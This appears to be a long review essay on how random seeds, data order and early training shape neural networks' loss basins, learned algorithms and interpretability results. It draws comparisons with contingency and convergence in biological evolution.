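barrier = the maximum over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)],

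where L is the loss. Suppose two digit classifiers each have a loss of 0.1, and the worst mixture, halfway between them, has a loss of 2.3, about what uniform guessing among ten digits gives. The barrier is 2.2. If no mixture had a loss above 0.1, the barrier would be zero and the two networks would share a *loss basin*, a connected region of low loss within which models can be averaged without harm. Frankle and colleagues used the error rate in place of the loss and treated barriers under 2 percentage points as zero.

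Copies that branched at step 0 had the same initial weights and differed only in the data they saw. A small digit classifier showed almost no barrier, but for every larger network, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. The barriers disappeared when the copies branched later, though still early in training. For a ResNet-20 (a 20-layer image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10, branching was late enough after about 2,000 of 63,000 steps, or 3 percent of training. A larger network trained on ImageNet needed about 20 percent of its training.

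Copies made later also have less time to separate, which alone could explain the result. To check, Frankle and colleagues gave the copies a full-length training run after branching, restarting the learning-rate schedule. In the two networks they tested this way, the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment. The copies therefore stayed together because of the state the network had reached before branching, not because they had too few steps to separate.

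This experiment measures path dependence. Even with the initial weights fixed, a run's probability of ending in its final basin is low at step 0 and close to 1 after the first few percent of training. The basin therefore depends on the early batches as well as the initial weights.

The basins are separate only in the sense that a barrier lies on the straight line between two networks, so averaging them fails. This does not mean that high loss surrounds each network on all sides. Earlier work that Frankle and colleagues cite had already linked independently trained image classifiers by *curved* paths of constant low error.

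### When different weights are the same solution

A barrier can also separate two networks that have learned the same function, because their neurons may be in a different order. As Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) note in *Seeing is Believing*, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged.

Consider a network with one input, x, and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. The network then multiplies each neuron's output by an outgoing weight and adds the two products.

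| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 1 | 3, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Average of the two | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what a network computes. Because of this *permutation symmetry*, a layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings. Two networks can agree on every input even when averaging their weights gives a network that always outputs 0. Researchers therefore try to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before concluding that the two found different solutions.

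Entezari and colleagues conjectured that if two networks of the same type train on the same data, some reordering of one network's neurons should bring it into the other's basin, as *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) describes the idea. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, wrote algorithms to search for such reorderings and removed the barrier between two independently trained image classifiers. They also constructed a counterexample to the idea that only one basin exists. According to *Mode Combinability* (2023), their demonstrations relied on networks 16 or 32 times wider than usual.

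### Changing a single weight

The copies in Frankle's experiment saw different batches all the way to the end, so the disturbance never stopped. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, replaced it with a single disturbance at a chosen moment. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network until time t.
2. Copy it and change the weights of one copy slightly.
3. Train both copies to the end on identical batches, with identical augmentation and deterministic arithmetic. Without the change in step 2, they would finish exactly alike.
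4. Measure the barrier between them, both before and after relabelling neurons.

They applied this to a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the start of training, changing one weight by far less than ordinary hardware rounding noise was enough to produce a barrier. Changes of the same size had much less effect just 125 or so steps later, 0.5 percent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth of the size of the initial weights, produced any barrier.

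Relabelling the neurons did not reduce these barriers. A better search might still find a matching order, but the same algorithm partly lowers barriers between networks with different initial weights, so Kwok and colleagues think it more likely that their copies learned different functions. Using a wider, shallower network reduced the sensitivity, as did a longer warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. Even together, these changes did not remove the sensitivity at the start of training.

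This experiment measures causal dependence. But when almost any small change would alter the outcome, we learn little about the particular weight that was changed. Similarly, the data orders in Tartaglini's same-different study may not have been special.

In the original version of the experiment that Jordan repeated, Summers and Dinneen changed the last bit of one weight, the smallest change a computer can represent. The altered and unaltered networks differed in accuracy by 0.2 percentage points after one pass through the data and by more than 10 after three. Most of that gap had closed by the end of training, when both were about 90 percent accurate. Yet when Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment with many different one-bit changes, final accuracy varied about as much as it did with new seeds.

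They also trained 100 networks identically for a while and only then let their seeds differ. When the seeds began to differ after 50 of the 500 passes, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the seeds differed from the start, and the spread shrank only gradually with later starts. This suggests that the first few percent of training doesn't settle everything, because if it did, the accuracies should have been much more alike.

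This seems to contradict Frankle and colleagues, whose similar network had settled after 3 percent of training. The results probably differ because the two experiments track different outcomes. Networks that have settled into the same basin can still get different test images wrong, and Jordan's analysis of fully trained classifiers showed that such scattered errors produce nearly all of the ordinary spread in accuracy. The two studies also used different learning rates and training lengths, which may explain part of the difference.

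### Starting from a pretrained network

Fine-tuning runs of image models mostly stay together, as one might expect, since a pretrained network has already left the sensitive opening phase of training. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a larger classifier on pictures in 100 classes and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. After full pretraining, changing the weights by 1 percent of their initial scale at the start of fine-tuning created no measurable barrier. When fine-tuning began instead from a checkpoint 0.24 percent of the way through pretraining, the network was nearly as sensitive as one trained from scratch.

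Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a replication of BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of five tasks, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint gave the largest barriers. These tasks were judging whether a sentence answers a question and whether one sentence follows from another. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on mathematics problems, and in some cases it became less stable with more pretraining.

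Kwok and colleagues suspect that long pretraining can fit a model so closely to its original corpus that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this explanation, and each fine-tuning result averages only two runs. Despite its lower stability, the fully pretrained model finished at 91 percent accuracy on the question-answering task, compared with 84 percent for the model from the earliest checkpoint.

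### Basins that correspond to different rules

A barrier between two networks shows that they differ, but not whether the difference matters to anyone using them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, linked barriers to differences in generalization using McCoy's 100 fine-tuned BERT models. They compared the five best and five worst models on the HANS sentence pairs that reuse the same words in a different arrangement. Models within each group were well connected, but substantial barriers tended to separate the two groups, even in the loss on ordinary in-distribution examples.

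Juneja and colleagues then clustered the models using a stricter measure, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models, and found two groups. Models in the smaller group behaved as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger group were sensitive to grammatical structure, but tended to rely on a different shortcut, judging that the first sentence implied the second whenever the second was a complete grammatical unit of the first. This shortcut fails on sentences such as "If the doctor called, the lawyer left", which does not imply "The doctor called".

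Behaviour also varied within a basin, since models near the edge of the better cluster behaved a little more like those in the other. Relabelling neurons with the method from *Git Re-Basin* did not help connect the clusters, because the method left every neuron where it was.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, located the difference by attaching the first layers of one BERT model to the last layers of another. When the two models came from different groups, joining them in the early layers barely reduced accuracy, but joining them more than three-quarters of the way through the network reduced it considerably. The models had apparently kept much of their shared early processing and diverged near the end of the network.

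Juneja and colleagues examined whether more training moves models out of the worse basin, using another task in which models judge whether two questions mean the same thing. As fine-tuning continued, some models near the boundary drifted into the better cluster, but those near the centre of the worse one became more firmly settled there. A developer could therefore try to detect an unwanted rule before training ends.

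In McCoy's 100 runs, the same pretrained model and recipe led to different rules, so the runs measure unpredictability. The drift between clusters suggests path dependence, but Juneja and colleagues followed each run only once, which doesn't show whether a model that stayed in the worse cluster would have left it with different batches. Analytic replays from their checkpoints could settle this.

### Whether later training erases history

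Even after a run has settled into a basin, further training could reduce differences left by its starting point. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested this for the overall size of the initial weights in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*. They trained small image classifiers with 25 different sizes of initial weights, using ten seeds for each. Under plain gradient descent with a low learning rate, average test accuracy was 85 percent for the smallest initial weights and 59 percent for the largest, although all the networks fitted at least 99.5 percent of the training images. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes left the gap essentially unchanged.

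A network with two weights, a and b, shows how the starting weights can settle the outcome. Its output is ab and the correct output is 6, so the loss is (ab − 6)². The gradient is 2(ab − 6)b for a and 2(ab − 6)a for b. With very small steps, a² and b² both change at the rate −4(ab − 6)ab, so the difference a² − b² stays constant. A run that starts with a difference of 5 can end at a = 3 and b = 2, and one that starts at 35 can end at a = 6 and b = 1. The loss and gradient are zero at both endpoints, so further training doesn't change the weights.

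Weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero, shrinks a² − b² exponentially, so both runs end near a = b. The amount of shrinkage depends on the strength of the decay multiplied by the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. In the image classifiers, a 17-point gap in accuracy remained when this product was about 0.9, but the gap was below one point when it was about 4.7. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the gap to about 4 points without any weight decay. A well-tuned standard recipe removed it.

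Das and colleagues averaged over seeds before measuring causal dependence on a setting in the training recipe, so their result does not imply that good recipes make seeds irrelevant. Kwok's networks also trained at a high learning rate, in one variant with weight decay, and one tiny early change still led them to different basins. The effect of the initial weights' size can fade during training while their effect on which basin the network reaches persists.

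The order in which a network sees its training data can also have a lasting effect. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small digit classifiers, each pair from the same initial weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then received identical training on all ten digits. In 16 pairs, both networks reached at least 97 percent accuracy and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but they still disagreed on about 3 percent of test images.

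Their internal activity also differed. Mutlu scored the difference on a scale where 0 means that two networks represent the images in essentially the same way. The matched pairs averaged 0.14, and a separate set of five pairs averaged 0.19 after 50,000 steps of shared training and showed no sign of falling towards zero. The difference had little effect on what the networks could be used for. When Mutlu trained new output layers on the two networks' internal activity, with 500 examples per digit, the results were practically equivalent.

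It is harder to say that the order of the digits caused the remaining difference in any specific way. Mutlu's controls varied the task and the type of neuron, but did not include pairs of networks with the same training history that differed only by a small change to one weight. Early training is so unstable that such pairs might have ended up just as far apart.

A trace of the seed can remain in a language model after training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights. With one seed, the model predicted the same token, from a vocabulary of around 50,000, for about 10 percent of the inputs, and with another seed it favoured a different token. They then trained a model on a large collection of web text and compared its internal responses to random text with those it had before training. The correlation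 was weak, but consistently higher than for models that had started from a different seed.

Such a trace can identify a model without affecting anything a user would notice. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, looked for differences in the text that models write. They trained three 1-billion-weight models that differed only in the seed and scored nearly the same on standard tests. A classifier given a passage named the right model 46 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. Counting words worked almost as well, so the models differed mainly in how often they used particular words.

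In longer runs, Suzuki and colleagues varied either the initial weights or the data order and repeated the test at checkpoints from 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens. The models became harder to tell apart as training went on, so at least this effect of chance was fading. But after they fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained model on the same examples in different orders, the classifier could again tell the copies apart, with 40 percent accuracy.

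## Different internal computations for the same task

Mutlu's paired digit classifiers still differed in their internal activity after long shared training. But one algorithm can produce activity that looks different in different networks, so this doesn't show that the two networks in a pair computed their answers differently. To find out, researchers have to work out how each network computes its answers. They have made the most progress with small networks trained on mathematical tasks, where they can list every possible input and use the mathematics to infer what a solution could look like.

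### Combining permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two of these permutations, a and b, the network has to output the permutation, ab, that has the same effect as doing b and then a. The 120 permutations form a *group*, roughly a set with a rule that combines any two members into a third and allows every step to be undone.

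Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks solve this with matrices, which are grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert a and b to matrices.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for ab.
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest when c = ab, because undoing c then puts every object back where it started.

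An assignment of matrices is called a *representation*, and a network could use six basic ones for five objects. In the "standard" representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices, a candidate's score is the number of objects it puts in the same place as ab, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer with two objects swapped scores 2. The "sign" representation uses a single number, 1 or −1, which depends on whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. It gives the top score to the right answer and to 59 wrong ones, so it can't solve the task alone. A network can learn several representations and add up their scores.

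In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the output scores. Deleting the remaining variation left the loss unchanged. Of the 128 neurons, 119 worked on the standard representation, 7 worked on the sign representation and 2 were always off. Removing the standard representation of ab from the neurons' activity raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

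They then trained 50 networks that differed only in the seed. Most often a network learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned more. The second 4 × 4 representation and the two 5 × 5 ones each appeared less often, at about the same rate. The 6 × 6 representation never appeared, so its rate under this recipe is probably below 6 percent. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer smaller matrices, but they did so only loosely. The networks also favoured the standard representation over the other 4 × 4 one, which would have performed better with weights of the same total size.

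Chughtai and colleagues distinguished two versions of the *universality hypothesis*, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. *Strong universality* means that the same features and circuits appear in every network trained in a similar way. *Weak universality* means that the same general principles describe all the networks, but each network implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. They found evidence for the weak version and against the strong one across seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds each. Every network fitted the three-step algorithm, but the networks differed in which representations they learned and in what order.

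No behavioural test could reveal this variation between networks that get all 14,400 possible inputs right.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, disputed the account of the circuits. They studied networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and concluded that the networks use *cosets*, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, the 24 permutations of five objects that leave the first in place form a smaller group, whose cosets are the five blocks of 24 that send the first object to each of the five places. If b sends the first object to third place, and a sends whatever is in third place to fifth, then ab is in the block that sends the first object to fifth place. This cuts the candidates from 120 to 24, and combining enough such tests leaves only one.

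The dispute casts more doubt on the three-step algorithm than on the results for the 50 seeds. Chughtai and colleagues identified each network's representations by matching its output scores to the patterns expected from those representations, and a coset circuit would have to produce the same scores. Still, the dispute shows that a detailed explanation can pass several tests without ruling out a competing one.

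### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition, a simpler task, shows more clearly how two algorithms can give the same answers. In addition modulo 12, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 gives 2 instead of 14. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found a network that solved such sums with angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the *Clock* and found a second, the *Pizza*, in networks of similar design.

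Both methods start by placing the numbers around a circle. On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees from the top and 5 is at 150. The Clock method adds these angles to get 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

The Pizza method takes the midpoint between 9 and 5 instead. This point lies halfway from the centre of the clock to 7, and twice 7 is 14, which is 2 on the clock. The midpoint of 11 and 3, which also add up to 2, lies towards 1, and twice 1 is 2. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each of the other answers has its own line through the centre, so a network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

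The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4. The first pair adds up to 0 and the second to 2, but the Pizza method cannot tell them apart. The formulas for the score of a candidate answer c show the same weakness:

Clock score = cos(30° × (a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

| Sum | Clock, right answer | Clock, nearest wrong answers | Pizza, right answer | Pizza, nearest wrong answers |
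|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 = 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 = 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 9 + 3 = 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, so no two numbers are exactly opposite each other on a circle, although some come close. Their networks also arranged the numbers on several circles in different orders, so a pair that was nearly opposite on one circle was not on another. A Pizza network got 32.8 percent of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4 percent with three. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

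The Clock method requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, which attention makes possible. The Pizza method needs little more than averages and absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues therefore varied how much a network could use attention, from none (every token gets equal weight) to the normal amount. Networks with little attention usually learned the Pizza method, and those with more attention usually learned the Clock method. The switch came at a higher level of attention in wider networks. Some networks near the boundary may have used the Clock method on some circles and the Pizza method on others.

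These experiments mainly show that the training recipe affects which method a network learns. Zhong and colleagues randomly chose the level of attention for each run, and in some experiments the width too, so the results do not show how often changing only the seed would change the method. The two methods also describe only part of what the networks learned. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers, met a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues left the other arrangements, including lines and three-dimensional curves, for later study.

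### What counts as the same algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single algorithm. This algorithm resembles a method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to reconstruct a number from its remainders.

To find 9 + 5 modulo 12 this way, one first adds the remainders after division by 3. These are 0 for 9 and 2 for 5, so the answer must have remainder 2, and the candidates are 2, 5, 8 and 11. After division by 4, both numbers have remainder 1, so the answer must again have remainder 2, and the candidates are 2, 6 and 10. The answer is 2, the only number on both lists. Each list is a coset, so this method works like the coset tests for permutations.

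A neuron can carry out such a test if its activity rises and falls in a wave as the answer increases. If the wave repeats four times between 0 and 12, the neuron responds equally to 2, 5, 8 and 11. Because 59 is prime, no wave fits it this way. A neuron instead responds strongly to answers near the peaks of its wave and weakly to the others. McCracken and colleagues call the set of answers it responds to an *approximate coset*. With enough waves of different frequencies, only the right answer is near a peak of every wave.

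McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, with four randomly chosen frequencies and a modulus of 59, there is at least an even chance that the right answer beats every wrong one by a tenth of its own score. For a modulus 100 times larger, eight frequencies are enough. Since random frequencies work, little pushes training toward particular ones, which may be why different networks use different sets.

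McCracken and colleagues found the predicted waves in the first layer of Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, across many seeds and settings. In the simpler networks, they could replace every neuron with a fitted combination of waves and keep 100 percent accuracy. Later layers of the transformers needed a more complicated formula. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that gave exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues also think their result supports Stander and colleagues' account of permutations. They conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for all groups, although they have not tested groups between the cyclic and permutation groups.

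The disagreement with Zhong and colleagues is mostly about how much detail an algorithm's description should include. McCracken and colleagues draw an analogy to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connected points one step further out at a time. Programmers can store the points in different ways, which can produce very different machine code, but they would still call it all breadth-first search.

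A good way to choose the level of detail is by what one wants to predict. The theory of approximate cosets predicts how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. It doesn't predict that a Pizza network with too few circles will fail on nearly opposite numbers while a Clock network won't, so someone looking for a network's weak points would need Zhong and colleagues' distinction between the two. A claim that two runs learned the same algorithm is incomplete unless it gives the level of description, because any two networks that add correctly are the same at the coarsest level, while even two Clock networks are different at an even finer level than Zhong and colleagues' if they use different frequencies.

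### Attention heads across Pythia seeds

Language models are too complicated for anyone to write down their whole algorithm, so researchers compare smaller parts. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which parts of two models can correspond. The parts can do the same job, appear at the same time in training, occupy the same position in the network, connect to other parts in the same way, or lie in similar regions of the space of weights or activations. In Trott's view, two circuits must at least do the same job to count as the same.

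He studied the timing and position of *previous-token heads*, attention heads that attend mainly to the token just before the current one. He used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At 16 checkpoints per model, he measured how much attention each head paid to the previous token in a set of English stories.

Strong previous-token attention emerged at about the same time in every model, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for models of different sizes had an average of 0.95. The position of the heads varied more. In the 14-million-weight models, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Only the layer can be compared across seeds, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, for the same reason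 that the order of neurons is.

By contrast, the digit-copying skill that Baherwani and colleagues studied appeared at widely different times across runs, although it also uses a previous-token head. The previous token helps to predict almost any text, whereas copying a string of digits is rarely useful and also needs a second head. A common, simple component may therefore appear at about the same time in every run, while the skills built on it do not. Trott's checkpoints were also too few to show differences of a few hundred steps.

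Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that help a model work out which meaning of a word is intended. For example, "marinated" shows that the lamb in "marinated lamb" is food, and "friendly" shows that the lamb in "friendly lamb" is an animal. They measured the distances between a model's internal representations of the same word in different sentences, and tested how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. In all nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model, performance improved sharply at similar checkpoints. Attention to the disambiguating word rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

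These results may not be independent of Trott's, because both studies used the same nine small models and may have found some of the same heads. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb" in the main release of the smallest Pythia, one of its two important heads attended to "of", so it had apparently been attending to the previous token. The other head still attended to "friendly".

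Rivière and Trott also disabled these two heads in the main release, which reduced performance more than disabling two other heads in the same layer. They did not repeat this test in the nine seeds, and Trott measured only where heads attend, so the evidence that the heads have the same function in every seed is indirect. A researcher who read that a layer 3 head was important and disabled layer 3 heads in another seed might well find no effect, even if that seed had an equivalent head in layer 4.

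### Differences that come from the tools

Some of the tools researchers use to look inside networks are themselves trained from a random seed, so their explanations could differ even when the networks do not. Comparisons like these assume that the difference comes from the networks.

One such tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns a dictionary of features and describes another network's activity at each moment as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then try to give each feature a meaning, such as a topic or a grammatical role. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same model with the same data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features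 were shared across seeds. They found similar disagreement in three language models, and it was greater with the most up-to-date kind of autoencoder. They concluded that a dictionary usefully divides up a model's activity but is not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Suppose a researcher trains one dictionary on each of two language models with different seeds and finds that 30 percent of the features match. On its own, this result is weak evidence that the models differ, because two dictionaries trained on a single model can have just as few matching features. To measure how much the models differ, the researcher would have to train several dictionaries on each and check whether features match less often between models than within one.

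Counting matches may also understate how much the dictionaries agree. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar one in another dictionary. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict its output. Individual unstable features had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of how the text was written.

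Gerasimov and colleagues explain the unstable features with an artificial example in which they knew the true features. The dictionaries captured the right *subspace*, meaning the right set of directions taken together, but split it into different individual directions. Similarly, two people could describe every place on a map without sharing any directions, one by how far north and east it is and the other by how far north-east and north-west.

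The results of circuit discovery can depend on the examples used. To find the circuit for recognizing crocodiles, a researcher runs a network on pictures of crocodiles and keeps the parts that seem to matter. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note that replacing a few pictures with equally good ones can change the resulting circuit unpredictably, even though the network is the same. To address this, they run the search many times, deleting a random selection of the examples each time. They keep the parts that appear in nearly every run, exclude those that rarely appear, and make no claim about the rest.

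They proved that, with high confidence, these decisions would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples. The value of r is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down,

where p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs that must agree. If p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, r is 5. The resulting circuits had up to 80 percent fewer parts and were up to 56 percent more accurate. The guarantee covers only changes to the examples, so a different search method could still find a different circuit.

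Even an exhaustive search of one network may find more than one explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They checked every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each as combinations of simple logical operations, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

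They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for each in the network. One computes "A or B" and "not both" and then combines them. The other computes "B but not A" and "A but not B". The standard test is to change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network and check that the outputs still match. Each algorithm passed this test in several places, with 159 perfect matches in all.

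The number of explanations generally rose with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may be different, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why. They also discuss the view that several explanations are acceptable if each one helps to predict or control the network. This view is reasonable for someone studying one network, but it makes networks harder to compare. Two researchers could examine identical copies of a network, find different circuits and wrongly conclude that the networks work differently.

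### Testing for a shared interpretation

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can check every such network, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They change parts of each of the two networks that don't matter for the task, which produces variants that should still use the same algorithm as the original. Then they compare internal representations to see whether each network is more similar to its own variant than to the other network. If it always is, the score is 0, which indicates different algorithms. If it is more similar only half the time, as one would expect if the other network were another variant, the score is 1. The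 variants serve as a control, which a simple comparison of two dictionaries lacks.

To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted. They built 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflects degrees of similarity, which is useful because whether two networks count as using the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes.

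They then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found that Pythia models use one circuit for this task and GPT-2 models use another. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between them was 0.13. A few pairs from different families scored higher, for reasons that remain unclear.

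These experiments compared model families and sizes, not different seeds of one training recipe. The nine small Pythia models would be a good next test, since the method could show whether those with the key head in layer 3 compute the meaning of "lamb" in the same way as those with it in layer 4. However, the method requires knowing which parts of a network can safely be changed. For language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuits, so errors in circuit discovery could affect the score.

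## Where independent runs agree

Separate runs also agree in many ways. Previous-token heads formed at about the same stage of training in every Pythia seed, and networks that learned modular addition repeatedly produced the same kinds of waves. Biologists call similar outcomes in separate lineages *convergence*, and the word fits separate runs equally well. Simon Conway Morris based his case against Gould on convergence.

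### Conway Morris's case against Gould

Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argued that evolution has "surprisingly few choices" because the environment offers a limited number of ways to live and only a few designs work for each. Unrelated lineages therefore repeatedly evolve the same designs. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes*, he compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along the easiest path to the ocean. Like the marble in Beatty's bowl, the drop ends up in the same place wherever it starts.

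His examples include the poisonous frogs of Madagascar, which evolved separately from the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics but share many of their features. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the theropods, the dinosaur group that gave rise to birds. A stranger case is *Haplozoon*, a parasite in the gut of marine worms. It is a dinoflagellate, and most dinoflagellates are single-celled, but it looks like a tapeworm, with attachment structures, segments that break away and a hairy covering.

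Conway Morris accepted that the citrate mutations in Lenski's flask arose by luck, but he called this contingency "of only parochial relevance" because most other microorganisms can use citrate. Wild *E. coli* can also do so with the help of plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between cells. In Nautilus' *If the World Began Again, Would Life as We Know It Exist?* (2014), he predicted that all twelve populations would evolve the trait given enough time.

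That prediction is compatible with Blount's results. But developers stop training at a fixed point, so a skill that every run would eventually learn can be missing from some finished models.

### When repetition counts against contingency

Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, point out that repeated evolution is not always evidence against Gould. Related species inherit much of the same developmental machinery, which makes some changes easier than others, so they may repeatedly evolve the same trait because of machinery that arose by accident. Powell and Mariscal call this "Gouldian repetition". For example, *Anolis* lizards on separate Caribbean islands have repeatedly evolved the same set of body forms for the same habitats, but they all started with very similar bodies.

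By their account, a repeated outcome is strong evidence against Gould when it has three properties. It is *specific*, meaning the lineages share a detailed structure and not just a vague description such as "keeps warm". It is *independent*, meaning inherited machinery does not explain the resemblance. And it has wide *scope*, meaning it depends only on conditions that would be common in other histories of life.

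Camera-type eyes are strong evidence on all three counts. They have a detailed structure, they evolved in groups as distant as vertebrates and molluscs, and light is available almost everywhere. Vertebrates and arthropods share a gene, Pax-6, that triggers the growth of eyes, but it does not determine the features that make the eyes alike. Flowers specialised for beetle pollination have evolved more than 20 times, but they are weaker evidence because they could not have evolved without beetles.

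Biologists often distinguish *parallel evolution* from convergence in the narrow sense. *Convergent and parallel evolution in life habit of the scallops* defines parallel lineages as those that start with similar forms and evolve the same new one, and convergent lineages as those that start with different forms and reach the same one by different routes. Many classic examples of repeated evolution come from close relatives, according to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (2015).

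Two runs of one recipe with different seeds resemble parallel evolution. Their initial weights differ but come from the same distribution, and the runs share everything else in the recipe. If every seed learns to sort circles and squares by colour, that may be because the architecture favours that rule, much as the lizards' bodies favoured certain forms. Researchers can test this by changing the architecture and training again, which is closer to convergence from distant starting points.

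### Matching units across runs

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers from different initial weights. All four were between 58.6 and 58.9 percent accurate on ImageNet. To compare the networks, Li and colleagues recorded how strongly each unit responded to the same photographs. For each unit, they then looked for the unit in the same layer of another network whose responses correlated most closely with its own.

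In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features appeared in both networks and others in only one. Matches were best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

A unit can go unmatched even when the other network contains the same information. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might represent faces with six units and another network with five. If each unit can have only one partner, one of the six will be left unmatched, although both networks represent the same range of faces. Like the sparse autoencoders in the last section, the networks seemed to share subspaces but divide them differently.

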